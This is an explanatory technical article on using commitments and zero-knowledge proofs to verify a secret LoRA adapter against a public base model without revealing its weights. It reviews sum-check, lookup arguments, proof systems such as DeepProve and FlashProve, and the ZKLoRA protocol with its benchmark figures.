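# Verifying a private LoRA adapter against a public base model without revealing its weights

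## The adapter, the base model and what there is to check

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a large neural network, called the base model, to fit it to a task such as reading contracts. The base model's own weights stay the same, and several companies publish theirs for anyone to download. The adapter's maker may prefer to keep the adapter secret because the data and training were expensive, and anyone with a copy can keep using it without paying again.

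The contributor, who owns the adapter, will not hand over the weights before being paid, and the base model user, who holds the public model, will not pay for weights that may not work with it. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) describes this problem and proposes a cryptographic protocol in which the contributor proves something about the adapter while keeping the weights private. An escrow service can settle who moves first, but someone must still decide what has to be proved before the money is released. Companies that host other people's adapters also need assurance about weights they cannot see, as do auditors who must judge whether a modified model stayed within approved limits. How an adapter works determines what a contributor could usefully prove to them.

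### What a LoRA adapter adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token position from one layer to the next. Such a vector is an activation. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying the activation x by large weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on new material, changes every entry of every matrix W. LoRA, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves W alone and places two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

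Wx + BAx.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. Multiplying by A reduces the activation to r numbers, which B then maps to d_out numbers. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W, but it can change the output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that a low-rank change is most of what a model needs for a new task. On GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

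The pair (A, B) beside one weight matrix is an adapter module, and an adapter has one or more modules per layer. A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix W has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 as many as W. The saving can be larger for a whole model. With rank 4 and modules on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes of storage, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters by 2023.

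The adapter's small size matters for proof as well as storage, because the computation needed for a cryptographic proof grows with the amount of arithmetic in the statement. In this example, a statement about BAx involves only the adapter's 131,072 weights and not the 16.8 million in the base matrix. Proving everything the combined model computes would require including the base model's weights too.

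Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base. From there, only A and B change. The formula allows the trained pair to be used with any matrix of the same size as W. The pair is tied to this particular W only through training, because each update to A and B depended on what the rest of the model did. Checking only the multiplication therefore can't show whether the pair was trained with W.

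A developer can run the finished adapter in two ways. In the unmerged form A and B stay separate, and the computer works out BAx alongside Wx. The adapter is then useless without its base model, as the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, points out, but one copy of the base can serve many adapters in turn. In the merged form the developer computes W + BA once and stores the sum in place of W, which removes the extra step and its delay. Hu and colleagues note that one can subtract BA again to get the original matrix back. On a real machine this holds only approximately, because the computer rounds each of the 16.8 million sums, and the rounding errors have no low-rank pattern. Once the sum is stored, the adapter no longer exists as a separate object. The merging function in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* returns a standalone model and does not keep the adapter weights in memory.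 (PEFT, for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a widely used software library for adapters.)

With an unmerged adapter, the user can run the public W locally and needs proof only about BAx. A merged model is a full set of altered matrices, whether the user receives it or it runs on someone else's machine, so the user needs to check how those matrices relate to the public ones.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

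The contributor can commit to the adapter's weights without revealing them by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the weights and a random number. A commitment is binding if the contributor cannot later find different weights that fit the same value, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the weights. One simple way to build one is to hash the weights together with a long random number. A hash function is a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 32 bytes, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Without the random number, anyone who guessed the weights could confirm the guess by hashing them.

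A commitment can hide meaningless values. To prove something about the committed values without revealing them, the contributor needs a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose the contributor has committed to A and B, receives an activation x from the user, and returns a vector y, claiming that y = BAx for the committed matrices. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proofs of training, lists the three properties that a proof of such a claim should have.

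- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the user accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the user rejects, except with negligible probability, whatever the contributor tries.
- Zero-knowledge: the user learns that the statement is true and nothing more.

The last property requires a procedure, called the simulator, that is given the statement but not the secret and produces records of the exchange that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Since the user could have produced such a record alone, the user cannot learn anything about the secret from the exchange. This guarantee covers only the proof. In the example, the user also receives y, which is part of the statement and may itself carry information about the adapter.

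Soundness is perhaps the more surprising property, since the user never reads the matrices. It usually depends on a random challenge that the contributor cannot predict. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) encodes matrices as polynomials, has the prover commit to them, and only then chooses a random point at which to compare two expressions. Different expressions can still agree at a few points, but the chance of choosing one of these is at most the degree of the polynomial divided by the number of possible values. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the degree is 8,190 and there are about 2^256 values, so a false statement passes the check with negligible probability, below 2^-243.

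Strictly, a "proof" is secure even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is secure only against one with realistic computing power. Shang and colleagues define soundness against the second kind of cheater but still use the word "proof", as is common.

The contributor needs time to compute a proof, the user needs time to check it, and the proof's size determines how much data has to travel between them. A scheme can do well on two of these measures and badly on the third. Shang and colleagues compared two ways to prove that the sum of the squared changes to a 4096 × 4096 matrix stays below a limit. Groth16, a general-purpose system, produced a proof of only 192 bytes that the user could check in 3.2 milliseconds, but the contributor had to compute for about 11 hours. Their own method took 19.2 seconds to prove and 0.39 milliseconds to check, with a proof of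 67 kilobytes. For the different statement that the change has rank 8 or less, they report 28.6 seconds, 0.02 milliseconds and 2.2 kilobytes. These timings come from a Python prototype that simulates part of the cryptography, so they are better evidence of the trade-offs than of how a finished product would perform. Each timing is also for a single matrix, and a large model has hundreds.

### Five things "consistent" can mean

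Roy and colleagues write that their protocol verifies an adapter's compatibility with the base model. Compatibility, or consistency, can mean at least five different things, and an adapter may be compatible in one sense but not another.

The narrowest claim, the **product claim**, is that these outputs equal BAx for some A and B of the declared shape. A random adapter satisfies it. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation describes a debugging setting in the PEFT library that initializes the matrices so that an untrained adapter changes the model's output. A contributor could use that setting, prove every multiplication correctly, and sell the untrained adapter. An untrained adapter with the default initialization would also pass, even though B is all zeros and its outputs are therefore all zero. The claim does not involve W, so proving it cannot show that the adapter suits one base model rather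 than another of the same dimensions.

The words "for some A and B" also allow a different pair on every query. A contributor could have one adapter for medicine and another for law, and answer each test question with whichever does better. Every answer would satisfy the product claim, but no single adapter would have produced all the results. Switching is easy, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide explains how to replace one LoRA adapter with another inside a running model. The **same-adapter claim** rules this out. It says that every answer came from one adapter, fixed in advance by a commitment. The contributor must commit before seeing the questions, because otherwise they could still pick the adapter to suit the questions. The claim does not establish the adapter's quality or origin. The random adapter satisfies it if the contributor commits to that adapter and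 uses it throughout, and so does an adapter that its owner trained for some other base model.

A **difference claim** is that the fine-tuned weights differ from the base weights only in a permitted way, such as by a rank-8 matrix. This is automatically true if the user adds a separate rank-8 adapter to a private copy of the base, because BA cannot have a rank above r. The claim is useful for merged models and for packages that contain more than adapter modules. Hugging Face's software lets a developer retrain whole layers alongside the adapter, such as the last layer, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. Such a package can satisfy the product claim at every adapter module and still fail a difference claim that allows only a rank-8 change. A rank-8 change can also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The change would satisfy the difference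 claim but fail any reasonable test of behaviour that found the trigger. Shang and colleagues say that their proofs limit how the weights change and do not guarantee benign behaviour.

The **training claim**, the only one about the adapter's history, is that the adapter results from running a declared procedure on committed data, starting from this base. Liao and colleagues prove claims of this kind. Their proofs cover the model's computation on the training examples, the calculation of how each adapter weight should change, and the change itself. Of the five claims, this is the only one that would let a user detect an adapter trained from a different base. Checking it would not reveal bad data, because a contributor can train faithfully on a file of wrong answers and produce an adapter that gives wrong answers. The commitment fixes which data were used, but a user who isn't allowed to read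 them has to trust that they are good.

Most buyers probably care most about the **behaviour claim**, that the base and adapter together reach a stated score or stay within stated limits. A contributor can meet it by training on the test questions. If the declared data did not include those questions, the training claim is false even though the score is real. A score is also weak evidence of what produced it, as Reflection 70B illustrates. HyperWrite, a small New York company, announced this model in September 2024 as the best open model in the world. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tried to confirm the results, the published weights scored well below the announcement on a standard test of knowledge. HyperWrite then gave the firm access to a private version over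 the internet, where the firm saw impressive performance, though still short of the original claims. The firm added that it could not verify exactly what it had been testing, so the private version's good results were no evidence about the file outsiders could download.

Some of the five claims follow from others. The same-adapter claim includes the product claim for every answer it covers. A training claim implies a difference claim if the declared procedure is plain LoRA at a known rank and nothing else in the model changes. However, claims about weights or history don't imply any claim about behaviour, and they can't be inferred from a good score. A contributor who wants to establish several claims must prove them about the same commitment. Otherwise, the training proof and the test score could both be sound but concern different adapters.

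The claims also differ in how often the contributor has to prove them. The difference and training claims concern a finished adapter, so one proof can serve every later buyer. Product and same-adapter claims concern particular answers, so each new batch of queries needs a new proof. A test score needs one proof per test, but that proof has to cover every answer in the test.

### Declared names and file hashes

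Users currently get none of these proofs, only the name of a base model. On Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open models, uploaders can describe a model on a page called a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader can fill in a field called base_model, which the site uses to display the base on the model's page, let visitors search for derived models, and infer whether the upload is an adapter, a merge or some other kind of derivative. The adapter's configuration file also names a base. When a user loads the adapter, the software reads the name in this file, fetches that base and applies the adapter to it. Neither the field nor the file is evidence of how the adapter was made. Since BA can be added to any matrix of the right size, a wrong name need not cause an error.

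Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that the resulting family tree of models runs almost entirely "on the honor system". Much of the tree is also missing, because the base_model field is part of the model card and more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

A model's base can be disputed even when it is clearly declared. HyperWrite presented Reflection 70B as a variant of Meta's Llama 3.1, but somebody compared the published weights with Meta's and posted a result that, VentureBeat reported, pointed to the older Llama 3 instead. In *Weight diff visualization*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called yumemio asked for the same comparison on a later upload. Another user ran it on the first ten layers and concluded that this version did look like a LoRA fine-tune of Llama 3.1, as its card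 stated. Both checks relied on volunteers who had access to the weights.

The other common safeguard is a file hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one its owner published, the file has not changed since the owner computed the hash. A buyer can use this at delivery to check that the file received is the file agreed on, but the match does not show what the file was to begin with. As Shang and colleagues put it, a 32-byte hash cannot distinguish a rank-8 LoRA update from an arbitrary modification.

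When a model's weights are public, software can check its parentage better than volunteers can. Bin Adil and Aamir's program statistically compares a sample of the weights with known base models. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so. In a trial on 15 models from Hugging Face, it named the right parent for all 13 that had one to find, with no false positives. However, it relies on the full weight matrices, which an unmerged adapter's file does not contain. A merged model does contain them, but the program would have to read the weights, and a contributor who is still waiting for payment will not allow that.

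## Proofs of neural-network computation before adapters: how they work and what they cost

A contributor can prove what a computer did with a set of weights without revealing them. Cryptographers developed these proofs for whole models before anyone tried them on adapters. They were considering a company that runs a model on its own machines and sends customers only text, so customers cannot tell whether the advertised model or a cheaper one wrote it. The later protocols for adapters draw on the same few methods.

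### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a proof has to check it efficiently. Suppose somebody claims that WX = Y, where the columns of X are the activations at several token positions. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes less computation than multiplying W by X again. It picks a random vector v and compares W(Xv) with Yv.

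Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product WX has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims a product Y with 51 in place of 50. The verifier draws v = (3, 5) at random and computes Xv = (45, 61), then W(Xv) = (167, 379). It also computes Yv = (167, 384) and rejects the claim because the second entries differ. The gap of 5 is the error, 1, times the second entry of v, so the check would have missed the error only if that entry were 0. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime q and the verifier draws each entry of v at random from the q possible values, a wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/q.

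For 2 × 2 matrices the check saves no work, since it takes 12 multiplications and the product takes only 8. For 4096 × 4096 matrices the check takes about 50 million multiplications and the product about 69 billion. The verifier must draw v after the prover has fixed Y, because a prover who knew that v would be (3, 5) could add 5 to the first entry of a row of Y and subtract 3 from the second, and the errors would cancel.

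The verifier must read the matrices W, X and Y to run Freivalds' check, so a user who is not allowed to see one of them cannot use it.

### Sum-check

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, needs only one number from each hidden matrix. It treats each matrix as a polynomial. If the rows and columns in the small example are numbered 0 and 1, the entry of W at row i and column k is 1 + 2i + k, and the entry of X at row k and column j is 5 + 2k + j. These formulas also have values at rows and columns outside the matrices, such as row 2 or column 3, and the protocol makes its checks there.

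The claim WX = Y means that Y(i, j) = W(i, 0)X(0, j) + W(i, 1)X(1, j). The verifier picks i = 2 and j = 3 at random and computes Y(2, 3) from the claimed product. The true Y gives 100. The false Y, with 51 in the corner, gives 106, so a lying prover must now show that the sum on the right equals 106, when it is actually 40 + 60 = 100.

Next the prover sends the polynomial whose values make up that sum. The correct one is g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum, 106. The correct g gives 100, so the cheater has to send a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18k + 2k², which gives 43 + 63 = 106 and passes. The verifier then picks a fresh random value, say k = 7, and multiplies W(2, 7) = 12 by X(7, 3) = 22 to get 264. The cheater's polynomial gives 267 at k = 7, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more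 than two points, so the probability that this last step misses a cheater is at most 2/q.

In a larger matrix, k has several binary digits, and the protocol handles one per round, so a 4096 × 4096 product takes 12 rounds. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/q, where q is the number of values each variable can take. For this product, the random choice of row and column therefore contributes at most 24/q to the probability of error, and the 12 quadratics contribute at most another 24/q.

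With a 31-bit prime, 48/q is about one in 45 million. That is too high for most systems, because they replace the live verifier with a hash function. The prover hashes its messages so far and uses the result as the next challenge. Anyone can check the finished proof later, but a cheater can privately try millions of variants until one produces a challenge that lets a false proof pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does the model's arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime for speed but draws these challenges from a larger number system with about 2^124 elements, which reduces the error for one such product to below 2^-118.

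The verifier still has to learn W(2, 7) without seeing W, so the prover commits to W in a way that lets it reveal the polynomial's value at one point, along with evidence that the value is right. X(7, 3) usually needs no commitment because X is the output of the previous layer. Its value becomes the next claim to prove, and the protocol works backwards through the model to an input the user knows. Each step adds a little to the chance of error. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, lists three ways to cheat in such a chain: a false sum-check, a false table lookup, and a second opening of the same commitment. For a model with 1.3 billion weights and 512 tokens, the chain has 1,926 arguments, and their chances of error add up to less than 2^-209. That figure doesn't cover the security of the commitment, which rests on a standard cryptographic assumption.

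Plain sum-check is not zero-knowledge. A value the verifier learns, such as W(2, 7) = 12, is an equation in the entries of W, and enough equations determine the matrix. *Sable* uses plain sum-check, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. An adapter has far fewer unknowns to solve for. Systems that must keep weights secret add random masks to the prover's messages and use hiding commitments.

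### Lookup tables for softmax and activation functions

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that no low-degree polynomial reproduces. Softmax uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which the model uses as attention weights between tokens. Activation functions such as GELU transform each number in a layer separately. A proof system can list the permitted input–output pairs for these functions in a public table, and the prover shows that every pair in the computation is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses 16-bit tables, enough for 65,536 different inputs.

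A common way to prove this, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022 under the name LogUp, uses fractions. Suppose the table holds the values 3, 5 and 7, and the computation used 3, 3 and 5. The prover declares how often each table value occurred and shows that

1/(z−3) + 1/(z−3) + 1/(z−5) = 2/(z−3) + 1/(z−5) + 0/(z−7)

at a random z. If the computation had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(z−4). No counts on the right could match that term, and the two sides would differ at almost every z. Multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial, so the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the error here too. To handle pairs, the verifier supplies another random number b, and the prover looks up the single value input + b × output.

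The counts are taken modulo the prime p, so a value outside the table can go undetected if it occurs exactly p times, because its fractions then add up to zero. Large models need enough lookups for this to matter in practice. A proof for 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model requires about 700 billion lookups, while Solberg's p is about 2 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and gives each group its own counts.

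### Whole numbers in place of floating point

These proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, but language models run in floating point, where each number has a few significant digits and its own exponent. The simplest way to convert is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 256, 0.37 becomes 95 and 1.25 becomes 320. Their product is 30,400, which is too large by a factor of 256, so the prover divides by 256 and rounds to 119. This represents about 0.465, while the exact answer is 0.4625. To prove the rounding, the prover shows that 30,400 + 128 − 256 × 119 = 64 lies between 0 and 255, which takes another lookup.

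The numbers must also stay below the prime p. A sum that exceeds p wraps around to a small value, so an equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary numbers. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, not far below a 31-bit prime, so Solberg has to prove a size limit for every step.

The resulting proof is about an integer model that resembles the floating-point one. Proving the floating-point model's computation is awkward because the same input can produce different outputs. Floating-point sums vary slightly with the order in which the terms are added, which depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change every token after it.

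How much the two models differ depends on the encoding. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gives the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its score drops from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. About a third of the loss in predicting text comes from storing two attention quantities in 8 bits, and Solberg estimates that storing them more precisely would increase proving time by 30 to 68%. Wang reports that the lookup tables in *NanoZK* raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues also report no significant loss with their system DeepProve, discussed below.

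An adapter may add only a point or so on a benchmark, so a buyer should ask for the integer model's score with and without the adapter, and should not compare a proved score with a floating-point one. Song (2026) also points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if a provider proves one model and serves another, the two will eventually choose different tokens, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof. Whether a proof arrives also depends on hidden activations, so failures leak information. Solberg avoids the mismatch by serving the integer model.

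### From small classifiers to language models

SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used sum-check to let a client verify a small neural network's computation on an untrusted cloud server. The networks had three or four layers and used squaring as the activation function, because the method covered only additions and multiplications. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) added zero-knowledge and a faster treatment of convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers. It could prove single predictions and also a network's accuracy on a set of images, an early form of the behaviour claim.

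Two systems from 2024 handle larger models in different ways. ZKML, by Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang, compiles many kinds of model into circuits for Halo2, an existing general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, by Sun, Li and Zhang, is designed for language models and uses sum-check for matrix products, a special protocol for attention and a lookup argument for the other operations. According to the comparison in *Sable*, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-weight model's computation for 2,048 tokens, after a one-time 986-second commitment.

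zkGPT followed in 2025 and proved GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor with 16 cores. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, object that zkGPT is a partial implementation that proves a single token, and that zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax. Solberg treats zkLLM as a proof of the whole model but notes that the zkGPT paper does not state how many tokens its timing covers. Neither figure is a safe basis for estimating the cost of a full answer.

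The conference abstract of *NANOZK* reports 43 seconds of proving for "GPT-2 scale transformers", with a 6.9-kilobyte proof that takes 23 milliseconds to verify. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures, the 43 seconds covers only one part of one layer, including setup. Complete layers were measurable only up to a width of 128, and GPT-2's layers are 768 wide, so the figure of about 68 seconds per layer at that width is a projection. At that rate, one machine would take about 14 minutes to prove GPT-2's 12 layers in turn, though NANOZK proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. NANOZK can also select the most influential layers and prove only those, but Wang concedes that full soundness requires proving all of them.

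DeepProve, which Gailly and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in 2026, proves that a language model's finished answer was computed correctly, without retracing each step of generation. Because the model writes one token at a time, retracing every step would mean processing the growing text repeatedly. They report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and the user can verify the result in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proof over many machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

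Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. FlashProve, by the AI company Anthropic and several university researchers, hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the one previous proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model.

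The figure of 110 tokens a second includes every token the model reads. Solberg points out that, by default, each FlashProve proof covers 1,024 tokens of text but checks only the token that follows them. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's most probable token. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

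*Sable* covers those gaps, but it is not zero-knowledge and so does not guarantee secrecy. Solberg therefore recommends it for open models. It proves every token of a reply, the random choices made in generating it, and the point where it stops. On one graphics processor, it handled 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which costs about 6.4 cents at rental prices. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check. In August, a startup called Attestable announced a third fast system, reporting 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, but noze found that it had not published the name of its proof method or anything outsiders could run.

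### Proving the base and the adapter together

With these tools a contributor could prove the entire computation of base plus adapter. The contributor would commit to A and B once, with a hiding commitment. An ordinary commitment works better for the public weights W, because the user can recompute it from the downloaded base model and confirm that the proof uses the right base. The contributor would then run the combined model on the user's question and prove that the answer was computed using Wx + BAx at every adapted matrix and the unmodified public model everywhere else.

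Such a proof would prove the product claim and the same-adapter claim for every answer it covers. It would also prove the difference claim, because the statement being proved fixes the rank of BA and doesn't let the contributor change the model anywhere else. If the user supplies a test and the proof covers every answer, it would also prove the score for the integer version of the model. It would not prove the training claim, because the computation of an answer doesn't show how the weights were produced.

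The user would see only the answer, not the model's activations. This helps the contributor, because activations carry information about the weights. But the user loses some privacy. Wang notes that *NanoZK* does not hide the prompt from the prover, and the same is true of any scheme in which the contributor runs the model.

At DeepProve's rates, a 1,000-token answer would take about 5.7 minutes to prove with GPT-2 as the base and 11.6 minutes with Gemma 3, or 32 seconds at the distributed rate. The adapter would add little to these times because it is so small. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same answer would take about six hours with an 8-billion-weight base.

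The November systems suggest that this is too pessimistic. FlashProve took 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or about nine seconds per text, for a far larger model. *Sable* needs about 23 milliseconds per token at 4,096 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model would take 23 seconds or somewhat more. Both teams measured ordinary published models without a separate adapter, so these estimates cover only the base model. The whole-model option is therefore now practical for a single disputed answer.

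The 14,042 questions of MMLU, each preceded by five worked examples, come to nearly 10 million tokens. At the best rate Solberg measured for Qwen2.5-32B, proving all of them would keep one graphics processor busy for about 42 hours and cost around $105. A vendor might well pay that once for a valuable adapter, but *Sable* doesn't hide weights, and the contributor would have to repeat the work for every new test. FlashProve also needs an 80-gigabyte graphics processor and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a heavy requirement for someone who trained a 35-megabyte adapter on rented hardware.

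### Proving only the private part

Nearly all of this effort goes into proving computations that the user could do with their own copy of the base model. They can compute Wx, the softmax and the activation functions in floating point, without any proof. Only BAx depends on secret weights. In an adapter-only proof, the user runs the base model, sends the contributor the activation x at each adapted matrix, and gets back BAx with a proof of that product alone.

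Proving only BAx shrinks the statement to the adapter's own weights and removes the operations that are most awkward to prove. BAx is two matrix multiplications, which sum-check handles well, so the prover needs lookups only for rounding and for keeping numbers in range. The user runs the long attention computations that take up much of the time in *Sable*, and the contributor no longer needs a machine big enough for the base model. However, the two sides must exchange vectors in the middle of every answer, and the user sees x and BAx at every adapted matrix, which a whole-model proof would hide.

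## January 2025: ZKLoRA and the proof of each adapter layer

ZKLoRA, which Roy and colleagues posted in January 2025, is an adapter-only proof of this kind. Its three designers work at Bagel, a research lab that wants developers to earn money from open-source models. A developer would contribute an adapter to an open model, keep the adapter's weights secret and collect a share of the revenue. The team presented the protocol in July 2025 at a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. ZKLoRA is easy to confuse with VeriLoRA, a proof of training that Liao and colleagues first posted in August 2025 under the name zkLoRA.

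### From activation to proof

The user runs text of their choice through the base model on their own machine until the computation reaches a weight matrix with an adapter module. The user then computes Wx and sends the activation x to the contributor, who computes BAx and sends it back. The user adds the two vectors and continues the computation, repeating this exchange at each remaining adapted matrix. At the end, the user has the output of the base model and adapter together without having received A or B. Roy and colleagues call this stage multi-party inference.

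The contributor makes the proofs afterwards, one for each module. It first compiles the module into a circuit, a fixed list of equations that describes the calculation. For example, a rank-1 module might have A = (1, 2) and a B with entries 3 and 4. If the user sends x = (5, 6), then Ax = 17 and BAx = (51, 68). The circuit has three equations: u = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, y₁ = b₁u and y₂ = b₂u. These equations describe any rank-1 module of this size, and the contributor must show that some secret values satisfy them for the x and y that the user saw.

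Next, the contributor generates a proving key for making proofs about this circuit and a verification key for checking them. Some proof systems also need a structured reference string, a file of public random-looking values that both sides use. The contributor then runs the recorded activations through the circuit and writes down every value that occurs, including the weights and the intermediate result 17. This record, called the witness, stays secret. The contributor computes the proof from the witness and the proving key.

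In the last stage the user checks every proof with its verification key. If one fails, the user can reject the whole adapter.

No proof in the set refers to any other. The activation at the second adapted layer depends on the output of the first, but the user computed everything in between and so already knows that the activation follows from that output. An auditor who received only the proofs could verify each multiplication separately, but would have no evidence that the activations came from the public base model, or from any model.

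### The benchmark

Roy and colleagues timed the protocol with adapters for six base models. The input was a batch of three five-token sequences, so each proof covered 15 token positions. They report the average time per module for setup, which covers the circuit and its keys, and for proving. The last two columns below show these averages multiplied by the number of modules, which is the time one machine would need to handle the modules one after another.

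| Base model | Modules | Average weights per module | Setup per module (s) | Proving per module (s) | All setup (min) | All proving (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 24 | 24,576 | 38.0 | 31.6 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 49,152 | 43.6 | 34.9 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 26,624 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 20 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 163,840 | 57.4 | 47.7 | 31 | 25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 327,680 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 46 | 39 |
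| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 147,456 | 54.9 | 46.9 | 73 | 63 |

Verification took about one to two seconds per module. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, the user needs 80 to 160 seconds in total, after 2 hours and 16 minutes of setup and proving by the contributor. The abstract's phrase "nearly real-time verification" therefore describes only the user's share of the work. Each proof is separate, so the contributor could shorten the wait by spreading the modules over several machines. With 80 machines, setup and proving would take under two minutes.

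The size of the base model has little effect on these times because the statement being proved leaves out W. A module for Llama 3.1 8B took slightly longer to prove than one for Llama 3.3 70B, because the 8B adapter had slightly larger modules. Proving time also grows more slowly than module size. Mixtral's modules have 13 times as many weights as DistilGPT-2's but took only 2.3 times as long to prove. A straight line fitted to the six averages gives a proving time of about 27 seconds plus 14 seconds per 100,000 weights, so more than half the time for each module of the 70B adapter did not depend on module size.

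The 70B adapter was small. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so 80 modules means one adapted matrix per layer. The module size suggests that this was the key or value matrix, which the layer uses for attention. Both matrices turn 8,192 numbers into 1,024, so a rank-16 module on either one has 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 weights, exactly the reported average. They are the smallest of the seven large matrices in each layer.

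Developers often adapt all seven matrices, which would make 560 modules. If each module took as long as in the benchmark, proving would take 7.3 hours and setup 8.5 hours, and the user would need between 9 and 19 minutes to verify the proofs. But the other matrices are larger, and at rank 16 the biggest modules would have 589,824 weights. Adjusting for size, using the straight line above and a similar one for setup, raises the estimates to about 12 hours for proving and 14 for setup. These estimates are rough because the biggest modules would be well outside the range the benchmark covered.

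Fifteen token positions is also very little text. A buyer testing an adapter on contracts would need thousands of positions for a single document, and the arithmetic the contributor must prove grows in proportion. The benchmark used only one input size, so it doesn't show how quickly the times would rise. The published times also exclude the exchange of activations. Scoring an existing text takes one pass through the model, or 80 exchanges for this adapter. Writing a new text takes 80 exchanges for every token, because the model needs each token before it can start on the next. If one exchange over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges alone would take about 67 minutes for a 1,000-token answer.

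The adapter has 11.8 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as the 70B model, yet proving 15 positions took an hour. FlashProve, the whole-model system of November 2026, took about nine seconds to prove 1,024 tokens for a model with 400 billion weights. The two results are not directly comparable, since FlashProve ran on a data-centre graphics processor and Roy and colleagues don't name their hardware. But the gap is so large that an adapter-only proof probably doesn't have to take as long as ZKLoRA's. A protocol that exchanged activations in the same way but used a proof system designed for matrix products should be much faster.

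### The proof system in the software

Roy and colleagues write that their approach builds on Nova and HyperNova, proof systems designed for computations that repeat a similar step many times. The prover folds two instances of the step into one, then folds in the rest one at a time, so that a single proof covers them all. This would suit an adapter with 80 modules of the same shape, since the user could check one proof instead of 80.

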